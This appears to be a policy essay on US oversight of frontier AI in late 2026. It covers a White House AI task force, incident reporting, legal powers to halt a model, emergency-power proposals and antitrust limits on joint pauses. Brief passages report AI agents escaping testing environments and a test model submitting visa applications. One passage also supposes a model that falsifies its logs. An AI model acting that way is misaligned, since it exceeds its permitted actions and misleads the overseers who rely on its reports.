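Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its three other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. According to Stan, it has no statutory authority or budget, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure providers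 as well as AI companies.

The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

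Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of hacks, breaches and similar problems. This could matter a great deal because the state laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

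A company that heeds this warning and promptly reports an AI agent's escape to the task force may be giving evidence to Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, who could use it against the company. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Including METR may also make outside evaluators more cautious, whether or not the investigation is justified.

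American aviation separates the agency that collects reports of mistakes from the one that punishes them. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. An AI reporting system could likewise send reports of near misses to an office with no power to punish, while leaving the FTC free to investigate anything a company concealed.

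The government also has an earlier voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The White House had kept the framework confidential, and in September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it. As long as a framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ignored a trigger or never had one.

### Whether anyone in government could order a halt

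Neither the accord nor the task force gives anyone the power to order a halt. The task force can ask a company to stop a model, and Trump can put great pressure on the company's managers, but neither the request nor the pressure is legally binding.

In early December 2026 the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarized in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' models had found weaknesses in existing methods. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they announced no pause. The case for a pause was debatable, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the government and the companies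 agreed the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Even with stronger evidence of danger, the agency might have lacked the power to order a pause.

A president who gave an order that no law authorized could lose in court. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. A 72-hour hold might expire before a court gave a final ruling, but a company could ask a judge to block it the day it began.

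Judges can order a halt themselves. The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction if it has reason to believe a company is breaking a law the agency enforces. But its lawyers would have to find a violation as well as a danger, and then persuade a judge who may know little about AI.

American officials already have legal immunity. The discretionary function exception would probably cover a task force member's advice to act or to wait, and the government would replace the member as defendant in a negligence suit. The president has even more protection, because the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from damages for their official acts in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982). But this immunity does not give anyone the power to halt a model, nor does it protect a president from voters who think a halt was unnecessary.

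The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, a power that American officials lack. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel resembles WHO's Emergency Committee, except that it can raise a concern without being asked. Commission officials are immune from suit for official acts, but the EU itself must compensate people whom its institutions harm unlawfully. The Commission must still decide whether to act, and its officials may still fear criticism from companies and governments.

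### Proposals for emergency powers

California's November recommendations would go further than current federal practice by letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Whoever gave the order would probably need little new protection from lawsuits. The California Emergency Services Act already exempts the state and its local governments from liability for an employee's use of discretion, or failure to use it, in carrying out that Act. If legislators added the shutdown power to the Act, this immunity would cover both a needless shutdown and a missed warning. If they put the power in a separate AI law, they would have to decide whether to repeat the immunity there.

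Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill in September 2025 that would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying advanced AI. Developers that refused would pay at least a million dollars a day. Because companies would have to wait for testing, no official would have to order a halt before release. The bill mainly sets duties for developers, so an official who cleared a dangerous model would have to rely on general immunity law.

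The Stafford Act, the federal law under which presidents declare most disasters, has the opposite gap. It protects the federal government from liability for its employees' discretionary decisions. But it mainly lets the president send money and help, and it gives nobody a clear power to stop a private company's model.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers a general power to make urgent regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. An out-of-control AI model could plausibly qualify, but ministers would have to make that judgment while the evidence was still unclear.

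Another possibility is a body run by the industry. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. American stock exchanges work partly this way, and they can halt trading and have immunity when they do. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), a federal appeals court dismissed an investor's suit over how Nasdaq had suspended trading in a stock and then cancelled trades. Exchanges have this immunity because a federal agency supervises them under a statute, so an AI body with no statute behind it could not count on the same treatment.

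### Why a joint pause could be illegal

Competitors that agree to pause together run an antitrust risk that a company pausing alone does not. A joint pause would otherwise be a good answer to the fear that less careful rivals will take over.

The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. Customers can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Act does not let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous.

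Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers may well lose, because executives can publicly hold the same opinion without agreeing to anything. A signed pledge to pause after a certain test result would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

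An antitrust suit affects the alarm threshold differently from blame for a false alarm, because it can follow a joint pause even if the danger was real. If the decision-maker's expected loss from the suit is L, the expected loss from pausing becomes (1 − p) × F + L. The expected loss from waiting is still p × M, so the threshold becomes (F + L)/(F + M).

If a company manager faced the same losses as the official in the running example, 6.02 for a false alarm and 5.98 for a missed warning, the manager would join the pause once the probability of danger reached about 50 percent. A lawsuit adding 1 unit of loss would raise that threshold to about 59 percent, and one adding 3 units would raise it to about 75 percent. At 6 units, the manager would not join even if the danger were certain. A company that expects its reports to become evidence in an FTC investigation faces a similar loss, since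 a report may hurt it even when the warning is correct.

Altman and Amodei could both be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can stop their own models and publish their safety research without agreeing on anything. They can probably exchange some technical warnings too. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 guidance that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. A promise to stop if others stop is riskier, but it would best answer Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

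In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, or agree on standards that a smaller rival could not afford to meet. But guidance only indicates what regulators are likely to do. It does not stop customers from suing, as they did in the September case.

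Existing law may offer a middle course. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence or preparedness. Companies that act within an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether a joint 72-hour hold would qualify, and negotiating the agreement could take months, so companies would need to prepare it before an emergency.

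### The weakest links between a warning and a halt

A warning that must pass through several people can get lost even when each of them is fairly conscientious. Suppose each of four steps happens 80 percent of the time: an employee raises a real danger, managers who will not act themselves pass it on, the task force takes it to the president, and the president acts. The danger then leads to a government halt in only about 41 percent of cases (0.8⁴). The figures are invented, but they allow a rough comparison of remedies.

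| Change | Real dangers that lead to a halt |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Employees go straight to the task force in half of the cases that managers suppress | 46% |
| Better protection raises the employee's 80 percent to 95 percent | 49% |
| A task force official can order a 72-hour hold without the president | 51% |
| All three | 68% |

The first two changes mostly require legal protection. SB 53 already lets some California employees report to a federal authority, but legislators would have to extend it to contractors and to people outside safety teams. They could also protect reports of smaller dangers, such as a model that falsifies its logs. Requiring an auditor to report to the government would be another way to get a warning past managers who suppress it.

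The third change would give an official a power that Congress could limit to a short hold, which would expire unless someone else renewed it. That official would already have about as much protection from lawsuits as a statute could give. But the president could still dismiss the official for a needless hold, and AI companies would know who had issued the order. Unless Congress also set a trigger or required the official to record refusals, the official would have the same reason to wait as the one in the running example.
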